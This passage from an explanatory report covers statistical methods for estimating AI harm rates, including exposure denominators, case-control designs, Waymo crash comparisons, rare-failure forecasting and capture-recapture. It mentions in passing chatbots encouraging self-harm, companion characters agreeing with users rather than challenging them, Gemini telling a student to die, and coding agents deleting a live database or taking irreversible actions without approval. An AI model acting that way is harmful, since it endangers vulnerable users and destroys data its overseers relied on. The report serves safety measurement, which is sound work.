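Mengesha and colleagues gave each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means that they are 95% confident that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. They chose 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure, so harm in 2025 could range from 2 to 8 million conversations and exposure from 8 to 18 million. They then drew random values from these ranges many times and recorded whether exposure and harm per conversation rose or fell, counting changes of less than about 5% as flat.

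The published result is 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating, where "escalating" means that both exposure and harm per conversation rose. With the team's inputs, harm per conversation falls in about 82% of the draws and rises in about 14%. The team subtracts the second figure from the first to measure how clear the direction is, which gives about 69%. It divides that 69% between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to the draws and calls the remainder unclassifiable. The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, and the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation, given the team's inputs, is about 82%.

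Even the 82% depends on factors that the team chose by judgement. The model samples harm and exposure independently, although the team calculated one from the other. If the estimated number of users is too high, both figures are too high by the same proportion and the rate doesn't change. Sampling them independently makes the rate look more uncertain than such errors warrant, so the model is too cautious in this respect. But it can't account for mistakes in basic assumptions, such as that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT.

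That assumption became more important over the two years, as OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60%. By May 2026, Google had not published a figure for Gemini comparable to OpenAI's 0.15%. Character.AI had about 45 million monthly users worldwide in 2025, many of them teenagers. Its characters tend to agree with users rather than challenge them. Character.AI's users may well mention suicide more often than ChatGPT's, and OpenAI's tests don't show how the characters reply.

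If other chatbots had 40% of the relevant conversations throughout 2025 and did not improve, the overall rate for the year would be about 44% instead of 33%, and the number of harmful conversations would be about 5.3 million instead of 4 million. The rate would still have fallen since 2024, but by much less. A separate estimate for each kind of chatbot would be better, with none for companion apps until their makers publish usable figures.

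### Safeguards, human involvement and irreversible actions

Amount of use is only one exposure factor. Two agents that make the same number of tool calls can have very different opportunities to do damage if one can only read files and the other can delete them. Anthropic notes that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured some of these factors in a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A Claude model reviewed each call in context and classified 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to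 a customer.

Restricted permissions reduce exposure by limiting what the agent can damage, and a person who has to approve a command can stop it before it runs. Reversibility matters after a mistake, because somebody can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't unsend an email. In the sample, 0.8% amounts to about 8,000 calls.

For accidents that nobody can stop or undo, the relevant exposure is the number of irreversible actions taken without a human involved. The published percentages aren't enough to calculate this number. If people were involved equally often in every kind of action, about 2,200 of the 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample would have had no human involved. If most irreversible actions came from automatic mailing systems, the number could be close to 8,000.

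Human involvement was also less common in difficult work, falling from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. These figures are upper limits, because Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a human when none was involved, for instance when an agent was analysing a message that a person had written. Anthropic's checks found that Claude was nearly always right when it classified a call as having no human involvement.

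Exposure can change as users gain experience, even if the agent stays the same. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, newer users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Some supervision had therefore shifted from approvals to interruptions, which a measure of approvals alone would miss. Medians can also hide changes in extreme use. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

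The sample has gaps that limit its use as a denominator. Anthropic could not link separate API calls into complete tasks, so long jobs with many small steps, especially in software engineering, are overrepresented. Anthropic couldn't always tell real actions from simulated ones, and many of the riskiest calls seemed to be security tests. It couldn't see whether a customer's staff reviewed the agent's work later. A company that deploys an agent can fill most of these gaps from its own records by noting, for each task, what the agent had permission to do, who approved its actions and which actions were irreversible.

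## Testing whether a suspected factor raises the risk

A clinic may suspect that companion apps are more dangerous than ordinary chatbots for people in distress, or a developer may suspect that agents do more damage when nobody approves their commands. How well they can test this depends on their data. Incident records alone can only suggest where to look. Investigators can draw much stronger conclusions if they can also study people who came to no harm, or if they know the amount of exposure.

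### Incident records alone

Drug regulators collect reports of side effects, usually without knowing how many people took each drug. To find leads in these reports, analysts use the *proportional reporting ratio*. It compares the share of one drug's reports that mention a particular side effect with the share among all other drugs' reports. A brief search found no published study that applies the ratio to AI incidents, but the arithmetic would be the same. Suppose a database holds these records:

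| | Self-harm | Other harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbots | 12 (a) | 28 (b) | 40 |
| Other chatbots | 30 (c) | 570 (d) | 600 |

Proportional reporting ratio = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)]

Self-harm makes up 30% of the records on companion chatbots and 5% of those on other chatbots, so the ratio is 6. A study of a class of heart drugs, *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists*, gives typical thresholds for a lead: a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce. It is about 38 here, so companion chatbots easily qualify as a lead.

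Some kinds of uneven reporting don't change the ratio. If journalists were twice as likely to cover any incident involving a companion chatbot, a and b would both double and the ratio would stay at 6. But if a famous lawsuit doubled only the coverage of self-harm incidents involving companion chatbots, the ratio would rise to 9.2.

The ratio can also rise when a product gets safer. Suppose the makers of companion chatbots fix the faults behind 20 of the 28 other records. Self-harm then makes up 12 of 20 records and the ratio doubles to 12, although users harm themselves as often as before. A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate and doesn't measure risk. *Exploring Connections Between Weight‐Loss Medications and Thyroid Cancer* similarly warns that a closely related measure, the reporting odds ratio (ad ÷ bc), shows neither absolute risk nor causation.

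The comparison group matters too. If the second row also covered driverless cars and facial recognition, almost any chatbot would stand out for self-harm.

### Harmed and unharmed cases

In a *case-control study*, the investigator starts with people who came to harm (the cases), finds similar people who did not (the controls), and checks how many in each group had the suspected factor. Suppose 40 of 100 chatbot users who injured themselves had talked to the chatbot every night, compared with 80 of 400 unharmed users of the same age. The odds of nightly use are 40 to 60 among the cases and 80 to 320 among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an *odds ratio* of 2.7. When harm is rare, this is close to the ratio of the risks, so nightly users would have about 2.7 times the risk of other users. The investigator doesn't need to know how many people use the chatbot.

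The nightly conversations may still not be the cause. Lonely people may talk to chatbots more and also be more likely to injure themselves, whatever the chatbot replies. Loneliness would then be a *confounder*, something that affects both the suspected factor and the harm. The investigator could choose controls who were as lonely as the cases, if someone had measured loneliness before the injury. But that study could not test whether loneliness itself raises the risk, because matching would make it equally common in both groups.

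*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) used a similar design for cars. It matched each of 548 crashes of automated vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven ones that happened at or near the same place, on the same type of road, and at a similar time and day of the week. The odds ratio was 5.25 for dawn or dusk, 1.99 for turning and 0.34 for rain.

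These ratios are easy to misread because the controls were also crashes, not safe trips. Suppose human drivers have four crashes per million miles both in daylight and at dusk, while automated vehicles have 0.5 in daylight and two at dusk. If both do the same share of their driving at dusk, the odds ratio for dusk is 4, even though automated vehicles crash half as often as human drivers at dusk. Abdel-Aty and Ding say they aimed to compare the characteristics of crashes, not to compare crashes with safe driving. But they also describe automated vehicles' crashes as more frequent than human drivers' at dawn, at dusk and in turns, and this design can't show how frequent crashes are.

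The result for dawn and dusk also depends on what the analysis adjusts for. In the full data, which included cars with driver assistance, 3.5% of the automated vehicles' crashes happened at dawn or dusk, compared with 4.9% of human drivers' crashes. The higher odds came from two statistical models that adjust for several factors at once, one fitted to the full data and one to the matched sample. Since the study also matched crashes by time of day, most of the remaining differences in light presumably came from the season or from loose matching.

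A company with driving logs could do better by using uneventful moments as controls. For each crash, it could pick several moments when one of its cars passed the same place without incident, then compare the light, the weather and what the car was doing.

### Counts and exposure

An investigator who knows the amount of exposure can use a *count regression*, which estimates how the number of incidents changes with several factors at once. Abraham and colleagues used one to study 296 deepfake incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated between March 2017 and September 2025. Their equation was:

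log(Expected incidents in month t) = α + β₁t + β₂t² + β₃ × Attention + log(Exposure)

- **α** sets the baseline level.
- **β₁t + β₂t²** is a smooth trend over time. The squared term lets it speed up or slow down.
- **β₃ × Attention** allows for publicity, which they measured by Google searches for "deepfake".
- **log(Exposure)** is the *offset*. It has no coefficient to estimate, so doubling the exposure doubles the expected incidents. The other terms therefore describe incidents per unit of exposure.

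To test another factor, such as whether a website checks users' ages, an investigator would add a term for it to the model. Raising e to the power of a coefficient turns it into a ratio. The coefficient for attention was 0.633, which gives a ratio of 1.88, or 88% more incidents in a month when attention was one standard deviation higher. But the standard error implies a 95% range from 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many, so we can't tell from these data whether attention mattered.

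Poisson regression, the simplest regression for counts, assumes that the variance of the counts equals their mean. Deepfake incidents come in bursts, so Abraham and colleagues used negative binomial regression, which allows a larger variance. A Poisson model would have made the estimates look more certain than they were.

They then measured how far each month's incident count was above or below the model's prediction, and used software to look for dates when the average gap changed. In the main analysis, they found a lasting rise from March 2022, although raw counts surged only in 2023.

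### How much rests on GitHub stars

That analysis measured exposure by the number of stars programmers had given eight deepfake programs on GitHub, which could miss a sudden change in use. If a new phone app let a million people make deepfakes but its code wasn't on GitHub, incidents would jump while the stars stayed the same. The model would then show more incidents per unit of exposure, even though each use was no more dangerous than before. A change of this kind could have caused the March 2022 rise. Abraham and colleagues accept that their results describe reporting in relation to the availability of tools, not risk adjusted for exposure.

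A gradual error would affect the date much less. If the stars understated the growth in use by 2% every month, the trend terms would compensate and the predictions would stay the same, but the estimated trend would be wrong. The model gave weak evidence that incidents per unit of exposure were accelerating (p = 0.055), though the same pattern would appear if real use were accelerating faster than the stars.

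Abraham and colleagues varied how quickly old stars lost value. The lasting rise began in February 2022 with half-lives of six and 12 months, and in September 2021 in a rerun with the original 24 months. In these tests, they did not replace stars with another measure, such as downloads or visits to deepfake websites.

The date also depends on how many parts the software divides the period into. With five parts instead of three, the main jump moved to January 2023, about when the raw counts surged. In the last part, from February to September 2025, the adjusted level fell back to about its long-term average. The database was then gaining 13.2 incidents a month, more than ever before, but the number of stars had also grown. The evidence better supports a rise sometime between late 2021 and early 2023 than one in March 2022 specifically, and it doesn't settle whether the rise lasted.

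Adjusting for attention can also hide a real increase, because incidents attract attention. For example, the deepfakes of Taylor Swift that spread in January 2024 drew worldwide attention. If such incidents lead to more searches, adjusting for searches may remove part of a real rise in harm along with the effect of publicity.

### What Waymo's comparison group has to match

Driverless cars have a much better measure of exposure. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026 and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. Its estimate for human drivers over the same distance and in the same areas is 3.77, so Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes. The result depends on choices about which human crashes to count and how.

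The comparison must use the same definition of a crash for both groups. Waymo must report even contact that only scratches a car, while most human crash data come from police reports. Comparing only injury crashes largely avoids this problem, but American regulators estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human rate to account for them. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the gap would be smaller, but Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes.

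The two crash rates must also count the same unit. In American police data, a crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average. Nationally, there are 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company's figures count each of its own cars that crashes, so the right comparison is 3.3. If an analyst used 1.9 instead, a driverless fleet as safe as human drivers would look over 70% more dangerous.

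Place is a strong confounder. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A fleet that matched local drivers in both cities but did 80% of its driving in San Francisco and the rest in Phoenix would have 5.8 crashes per million miles. If the human drivers in the comparison did 80% of their driving in Phoenix instead, they would have 2.9, and the fleet would wrongly look twice as dangerous. Waymo avoids this by using human crashes from the same counties and types of road, and by giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

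Waymo couldn't match the two groups by time of day because the mileage data for human drivers are yearly averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison understates the cars' advantage if they do more of their driving at night than people do, and exaggerates it if they do less. The human group also includes drunk and distracted drivers. That suits a city deciding whether robotaxis would make its present traffic safer, but a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a sober taxi driver needs a different comparison. Waymo says there are no public data on taxi drivers' crashes and mileage with which to make it. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

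The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent group, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than among human drivers, but a higher rate in Austin, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. Both findings can be right because they cover different periods and the institute also counted crashes without injuries.

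### Testing many factors at once

An investigator who tests enough factors will find some that seem to raise the risk purely by chance, as with the slices of test data described earlier. Someone who calculated a reporting ratio for every combination of 40 products and 24 types of risk would have 960 ratios. At the usual 5% threshold, about 48 would appear statistically significant even if no product differed from the rest.

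The *Bonferroni correction*, the strictest common remedy for false positives from running many tests, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 960 tests and a usual threshold of 0.05, a result would need a p-value below about 0.00005. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), a study of drugs and severe muscle breakdown, combined this correction with a minimum of 100 reports per drug. Few AI products could meet that minimum, since the AI Incident Database held only 1,460 incidents in total by mid-2026.

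A less strict method controls the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false leads among those that pass. If an investigator sets it at 5% and 40 leads pass, about two of them are likely to be false. This method suits a first search, when somebody will check every lead.

Abraham and colleagues used the second method to test whether 22 laws, company policies and other events had changed the level of deepfake incidents. They compared the three months before each event with the three months after. Fewer than half of the changes were still significant after the correction. The level fell after TikTok updated its policy in August 2020 and rose after Facebook launched a competition to detect deepfakes in December 2019.

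Neither result shows that the event had an effect. The database was then gaining only 0.2 to 0.3 deepfake incidents a month, so an average three-month period held fewer than one. One case more or less could have changed the result considerably, and correcting for multiple tests can't make up for so few incidents. Other events in the same months could also explain the changes. Abraham and colleagues call the analysis descriptive, but they conclude that early action by platforms worked, which is too strong for this evidence.

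### When nothing has gone wrong yet

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the risk is zero. If each trial has a chance p of failure, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Suppose a tester reads 1,000 randomly chosen conversations and finds no dangerous replies. The true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 30,000 dangerous replies in ten million conversations.

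Waymo's figures show why the amount of exposure matters. Its cars had no serious-injury crashes in either Los Angeles or the Atlanta area. In Los Angeles they had driven 67.1 million miles, so the upper bound on their rate is 0.045 such crashes per million miles, well below the human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta they had driven only 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta data therefore don't yet show that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

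Testing each request to a chatbot only once can also miss failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave several small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each one 10,000 times. Most requests that looked safe in the first test therefore had a small chance of getting a harmful answer, which would eventually happen in a product with millions of users.

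Developers can try to forecast such failures before release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability that each test query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if it never does so during the test. They often calculate this from the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words. They then study how the highest probability grows as the number of queries increases. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of records such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that it often follows this pattern:

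log(1 ÷ pₙ) = C × n^(−k)

Here pₙ is roughly the failure probability of the worst of n queries, and C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate the constants from the ten test queries with the highest failure probabilities, then apply the formula to a larger n.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a failure probability of one in 10⁶, and the worst of 1,000 has one in 10⁴. The tenfold increase in queries cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent falls to about 2.7 at 10,000 queries and 1.8 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then fail about once in 60 tries, even though the tester may never have seen a failure.

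The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on the company's Claude models. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the test sizes they tried. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that used the whole range of test queries instead of the extremes were too low 72% of the time. An error of up to tenfold may be acceptable to a developer deciding whether to investigate further, but it is too large for a reliable estimate of how many users will see a dangerous reply.

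The method assumes that future queries resemble those in the test. If a developer tests a chatbot on adults' questions and it then becomes popular with teenagers, the forecast may be wrong even if the formula fits well. Attackers can also change their methods once they learn what works. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test queries from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast after launch. Their experiments covered increases of up to about a thousandfold in the number of queries. Popular chatbots handle billions of queries a day, so a forecast for a full release would have to go far beyond that range.

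### Scores based on incident counts

Some organisations want a single number for each risk. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose a score from 0 to 1 for each of 29 groups of AI failures:

Score = 0.35 × (1 − e^(−k × L × I)) + Modifiers

L is likelihood, I is impact, and k sets how steeply the score rises. The five modifiers cover the sensitivity of the setting, the level of regulation, technical exposure, the system's reach, and the risk that remains after safeguards. Together they account for 65% of the weight.

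The likelihood comes from ranking the groups by their number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, without adjusting for exposure or the reporting rate. A failure that affects one in a billion conversations with a popular chatbot could therefore rank above one that affects one in ten decisions by an obscure benefits system.

The counts also depend heavily on how researchers sort the incidents. Muhammad and colleagues list 25 incidents of deepfake abuse, while Abraham and colleagues found 296 deepfake incidents, about twelve times as many, in the same database at a similar size. The two teams may have defined the category differently. Muhammad and colleagues also describe sorting more than 1,200 incidents, but their counts add up to only 624.

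Such errors hardly change the final score. For a general-purpose chatbot, the modifiers add the same 0.4375 to every group, so a failure with a likelihood of zero still scores 0.438, and all 29 scores fall between that and 0.770. Deepfake abuse has a likelihood of 4 out of 5 and scores 0.756. Using the higher count would raise its likelihood to 5 but its score only to 0.770.

Muhammad and colleagues run 10,000 simulations to show how uncertain each score is, but they vary the likelihood by no more than 10% in either direction. That range is far too narrow for a likelihood based on press reports without a denominator.

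## Estimating what the data miss

Incident records can be incomplete in two ways. They may undercount a known kind of incident, for example by listing 40 deaths linked to chatbots when there were 400, so investigators need to estimate how many are missing. They may also contain no example of a particular hazard, in which case investigators don't know what to look for. Methods that ecologists use to count animals and species can help with both problems, but only for incidents that had some chance of entering the records. Investigators still need expert lists for the rest.

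### Counting missing incidents with two databases

To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them and later catch a second batch. If 30% of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about 30% of all the fish. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and two databases can take the place of the two catches:

N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

N is the estimated total number of incidents, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers in each database, and m is the number in both.

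Suppose database A holds 60 incidents in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm. Database B holds 40, of which 12 are also in A. A therefore has 30% of B's incidents, so its 60 are probably about 30% of the total, and the estimate of N is 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200. Together the databases hold 88 different incidents, which leaves about 112 in neither.

The investigator has to match the records correctly. If three of the 12 matches go unnoticed, m falls to nine and the estimate rises to 267. Allmendinger and colleagues kept doubtful records apart, a rule that would therefore make this estimate too high.

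The formula also assumes that incidents in A are no more likely than others to be in B. The main public databases almost certainly break this assumption, because they all depend on the press. Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD monitor share many of their sources.

Suppose 1,000 incidents happen and newspapers cover 100 of them. Each of two databases independently picks up 60 of those 100, and 36 end up in both. The formula gives 60 × 60 ÷ 36 = 100, which is the number of incidents the newspapers covered. The estimate misses the other 900, and adding a third database built from the same newspapers wouldn't help.

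Combining very different harms also makes the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 deaths, of which each database records 80%, and 900 minor injuries, of which each records 10%. Even if the databases record harms independently, the combined estimate is about 396 instead of 1,000, because the overlap consists mostly of deaths. Separate estimates for deaths and injuries would give the right total. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses groups such as periods or regions to estimate how many deadly incidents no reporting system recorded, and also estimates the number of deaths in those incidents.

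Correcting two groups separately for missed cases can change the comparison between them. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) studied ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among American military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Recorded cases gave yearly rates of 0.57 per 100,000 for those deployed to the war and 0.38 for the others. Correction raised the rates to 0.76 and 0.44, and the ratio between them from 1.5 to 1.7. But the result depends on the statistical model. Six models gave estimates ranging from 40 to 53 cases among deployed personnel.

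### A test on AI agents' logs

There seems to be no published capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. The closest work is *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), which used the method to estimate how many actions were missing from agents' logs. Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system and shut down two logging services together for 15 to 45 seconds. A separate ledger recorded every action, so Theodoro knew the true number.

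In the 277 usable runs, an average of 56 out of about 332 actions were missing from both activity logs. Estimates based on those two logs put the number missing at fewer than two on average. The 95% interval contained the true number in only 10 runs, because the same outage had affected both logs. Theodoro then compared the logs with a second list based on a different kind of evidence, the state in which the agents had left the system's data, and the interval contained the true number in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs, mostly for timing faults, and counting them as failures would lower the success rate from 97% to 90%.

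A bad estimate can look as precise as a good one. In a simulation, Theodoro removed from the logs a fifth more of the actions that had left no trace in the final data. The estimate's interval then contained the true number only 19% of the time, although it was barely wider than before.

An investigator therefore has to check how incidents enter each source. Coroners' files would be a better second source for deaths linked to chatbots than another news database, because a sudden death can reach a coroner even if no journalist writes about it. But if coroners examine chat histories only after a family has spoken to the press, their files will still overlap too much with the news database.

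### Measuring the reporting rate directly

Investigators can also find every incident in one place and check how many reached the database. *Device infections related to cardiac resynchronization therapy in clinical practice* did this for 171 patients with implanted heart devices at one university hospital. Nine patients developed infections within a year of the procedure. The national registry included only two of these infections, nine of the 59 major complications, and none of the five deaths related to infections.

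The reporting rate for infections was therefore 22%, but with only nine cases, the long-run rate could plausibly be between 3% and 60%. The missing deaths are more worrying, because analysts often assume that the most serious events are the best reported. A similar study of AI could examine every complaint and patient file at a few clinics that use a chatbot, then check whether the harmful cases appear in the public databases.

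Surveys of staff are less precise. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* combined surveys of health professionals and found that about 45% had encountered harm or a problem involving a medical device, while about 17% had ever reported one. Someone who reported one case out of 20 counts as having reported, so these figures don't give the share of cases reported.

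When the reporting rate hasn't been measured, an investigator can calculate how uneven reporting would have to be to explain a result. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues (2015) studied 10,624 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about surgical robots. They treated the counts as lower bounds, but assumed that injuries and deaths were equally likely to be reported in every type of surgery. They found 52.2 deaths per 100,000 operations in a group made up mainly of heart, chest, head and neck surgery, compared with 5.7 in gynaecology, urology and general surgery. For uneven reporting alone to explain this difference, deaths in the first group would have to be about nine times as likely to be reported as deaths in the second, which is hard to believe because manufacturers must report deaths in both groups.

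Changes in reporting can distort trends. Reports of broken instruments rose suddenly after mid-2012. Alemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the rise could reflect a change in the manufacturer's reporting practices that year and publicity about safety in early 2013.

### Estimating how many hazards are missing

To judge whether whole kinds of hazard are missing, an investigator can start with a *discovery curve*. Coders read the records in random order, and the investigator counts how many new hazards each further hundred records add. Suppose 500 records of harm from chatbots give this result:

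| Records | New hazards | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 22 | 22 |
| 101–200 | 8 | 30 |
| 201–300 | 5 | 35 |
| 301–400 | 3 | 38 |
| 401–500 | 2 | 40 |

The curve is flattening, so another hundred records would probably add only one or two hazards. The *Good-Turing estimate* gives a more exact figure:

Chance that the next record shows a new hazard ≈ f₁ ÷ n

Here f₁ is the number of hazards that appear in exactly one record, and n is the number of records. If ten of the 40 hazards appear only once, the chance is 10 ÷ 500, or 2%. A record picked at random from the 500 has a 2% chance of showing a hazard that no other record shows, so the next record to arrive should be about as likely to show a new one.

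The *Chao1 estimate* gives a minimum for the number of missing hazards:

Missing hazards ≥ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂)

f₂ is the number of hazards that appear in exactly two records. If there are five of these, the formula gives 100 ÷ 10 = 10, so there are probably at least 50 hazards in total. If many hazards appear once and few appear twice, most of them must be rare, and other equally rare ones have probably not appeared at all. The result is a lower bound because there could be any number of hazards so rare that they hardly affect f₁ or f₂.

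In this example, at least ten hazards are missing, but together they would make up only about 2% of new records. They could include the deadliest hazards, because neither formula takes severity into account.

Both estimates are sensitive to how finely the coders divide hazards. Suppose one hazard has five records, and a stricter coder splits it into five hazards with one record each. f₁ rises from 10 to 15, and the minimum number of missing hazards rises from 10 to 22.5. Coders should agree on their rules first and check every hazard that appears only once, because a single wrong label can add a hazard that doesn't exist. Duplicate records cause the opposite error by making a rare hazard look common.

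Neither estimate works with a fixed codebook. Allmendinger and colleagues found 22 of the MIT repository's 24 risk types among 1,901 incidents, but they could not have found a type outside those 24 because the codebook had no category for it.

### When technology changes

These estimates assume that the set of possible hazards stays the same, but new AI systems create new ones. A discovery curve based on records up to 2020 might have flattened, but it couldn't have included the hazard of coding agents deleting a company's live database, because companies weren't yet using such agents. The estimate of 50 hazards applies only to the kinds of system in use when the incidents happened.

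Reading the records in random order hides such changes, so the investigator should also draw the curve in date order. If the newest hundred records add eight hazards and the hundred before them added two, new kinds of harm may be appearing, or the editors may have started accepting a wider range of incidents. Using only the past year's records would make the estimate more current, but f₁ and f₂ would be less reliable with fewer records.

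### What developers and researchers expect

Another way to find missing hazards is to compare incident records with lists from people who think about risks in different ways. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares developers' model cards, the MIT repository and the AIID. The model cards came from the same collection of about 461,000 Hugging Face cards that RiskRAG used. Of the 64,116 cards with a section on risks, 85% gave no real information, mostly because developers had left the template unfilled. GPT-4o extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the rest, and removing duplicates left 2,863 different risks.

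The team then sorted the developers' risks and 869 incidents into the MIT repository's seven domains, with GPT-4o labelling each item three times. For the repository's own 967 risks, it used the existing labels. Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions, compared with 27% of incidents) and about systems that fail or perform badly (37%, compared with 24%). The other five domains were distributed as follows:

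| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Researchers gave much more attention than developers to effects on society. Malicious use made up a smaller share of each group's attention than of incidents. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues suggest that experts overlook these harms because the harms depend on unpredictable human behaviour.

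The evidence of neglect is much stronger for developers than for researchers, whose figure of 17% is not far below 22%. The developers' figures also include copied text, so a warning that appears on a hundred cards counts a hundred times. The team included the copies to measure how often developers mention each risk, but a developer who copies a card may never have thought about its contents.

A hazard with a small share of mentions can still appear on the list many times. Malicious use makes up 4% of the 37,401 mentions, which is about 1,500. The bigger problem is that many entries are too vague to act on. For example, the card for one model that makes videos from text lists the risk that it "outputs realistic faces". A reader would have to guess that scammers could use such faces, as they did in deepfake videos that helped them take thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. To find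 real gaps, an investigator should check whether each hazard in the incident records has an entry specific enough to have helped someone prevent it.

### What companies tell investors

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues compared these disclosures with 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had made filings both before and after the event. They classified both the disclosures and the incidents using the 24 MIT risk types. In half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed the incident's risk type beforehand and did not do so in its next regular filing.

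Coverage varied by type of harm. The filings disclosed the risk type for 67% of system failures, which include errors, false information and attacks on AI systems. They did so for only 2% of "social system harms", such as mass disinformation, damage to the supply of reliable information and concentration of power. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and its parent company had already disclosed that type of risk in its filings. The same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but the filings contained no matching risk.

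This is probably because companies disclose harms that could cost them money. Someone who suffers discrimination can sue, but nobody in particular can sue over damage to public debate, so leaving that damage out of a filing may be legal. Such omissions make filings a poor source for anyone listing hazards to the public.

Disclosure has improved overall. The share of incidents with an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but for social system harms that share has been 96% since 2024. Companies seldom seem to learn from their own incidents. When they hadn't disclosed a risk type before an incident, they disclosed it afterwards in only 9% of cases.

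The 2% figure depends partly on how narrow the categories are. When the team used the seven broad MIT domains instead of the 24 types, the share of social system harms missing from filings fell from 98% to 58%. But a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers then counted as a warning about damage to the whole information system, which is too generous. The study also leaves out companies that don't file with the Commission, including OpenAI.

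### What a missing record means

Incident databases favour sudden, visible harms, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge, so experts aren't necessarily wrong where they differ from the incident data. For example, we can't conclude from the 4% share for social, economic and environmental harm that researchers exaggerate it.

Records also can't include a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Ten years without one would be compatible with a chance of up to 26% a year, by the formula for tests without failures, assuming the technology stays the same. Forecasts such as the Delphi panel's are uncertain, but counting past incidents can't replace them.

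Sometimes the absence of a record is informative, though. Suppose experts list a hazard that they expect to have caused ten incidents by now. If the reporting rate for such incidents is 30%, the chance that none of the ten was recorded is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so the experts have probably overestimated the hazard. If the reporting rate is 1%, the chance is 90%, and the lack of records is almost no evidence against them. An investigator should therefore consider, for every unrecorded hazard, how likely it is that someone would have recorded its incidents.

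### Merging the lists

A merged list should keep hazards from every source and show the evidence for each. Allmendinger and colleagues recorded whether a company described a harm as possible, as something that had happened elsewhere, or as something it had experienced itself. The same three labels would work for a list of hazards. A clinic with a chatbot might write:

| Hazard | Evidence | Would an incident leave a record? | Next step |
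|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot overlooks a crisis late in a long conversation | Happened here: two complaints | Yes, in the clinic's logs | Search the logs for similar conversations |
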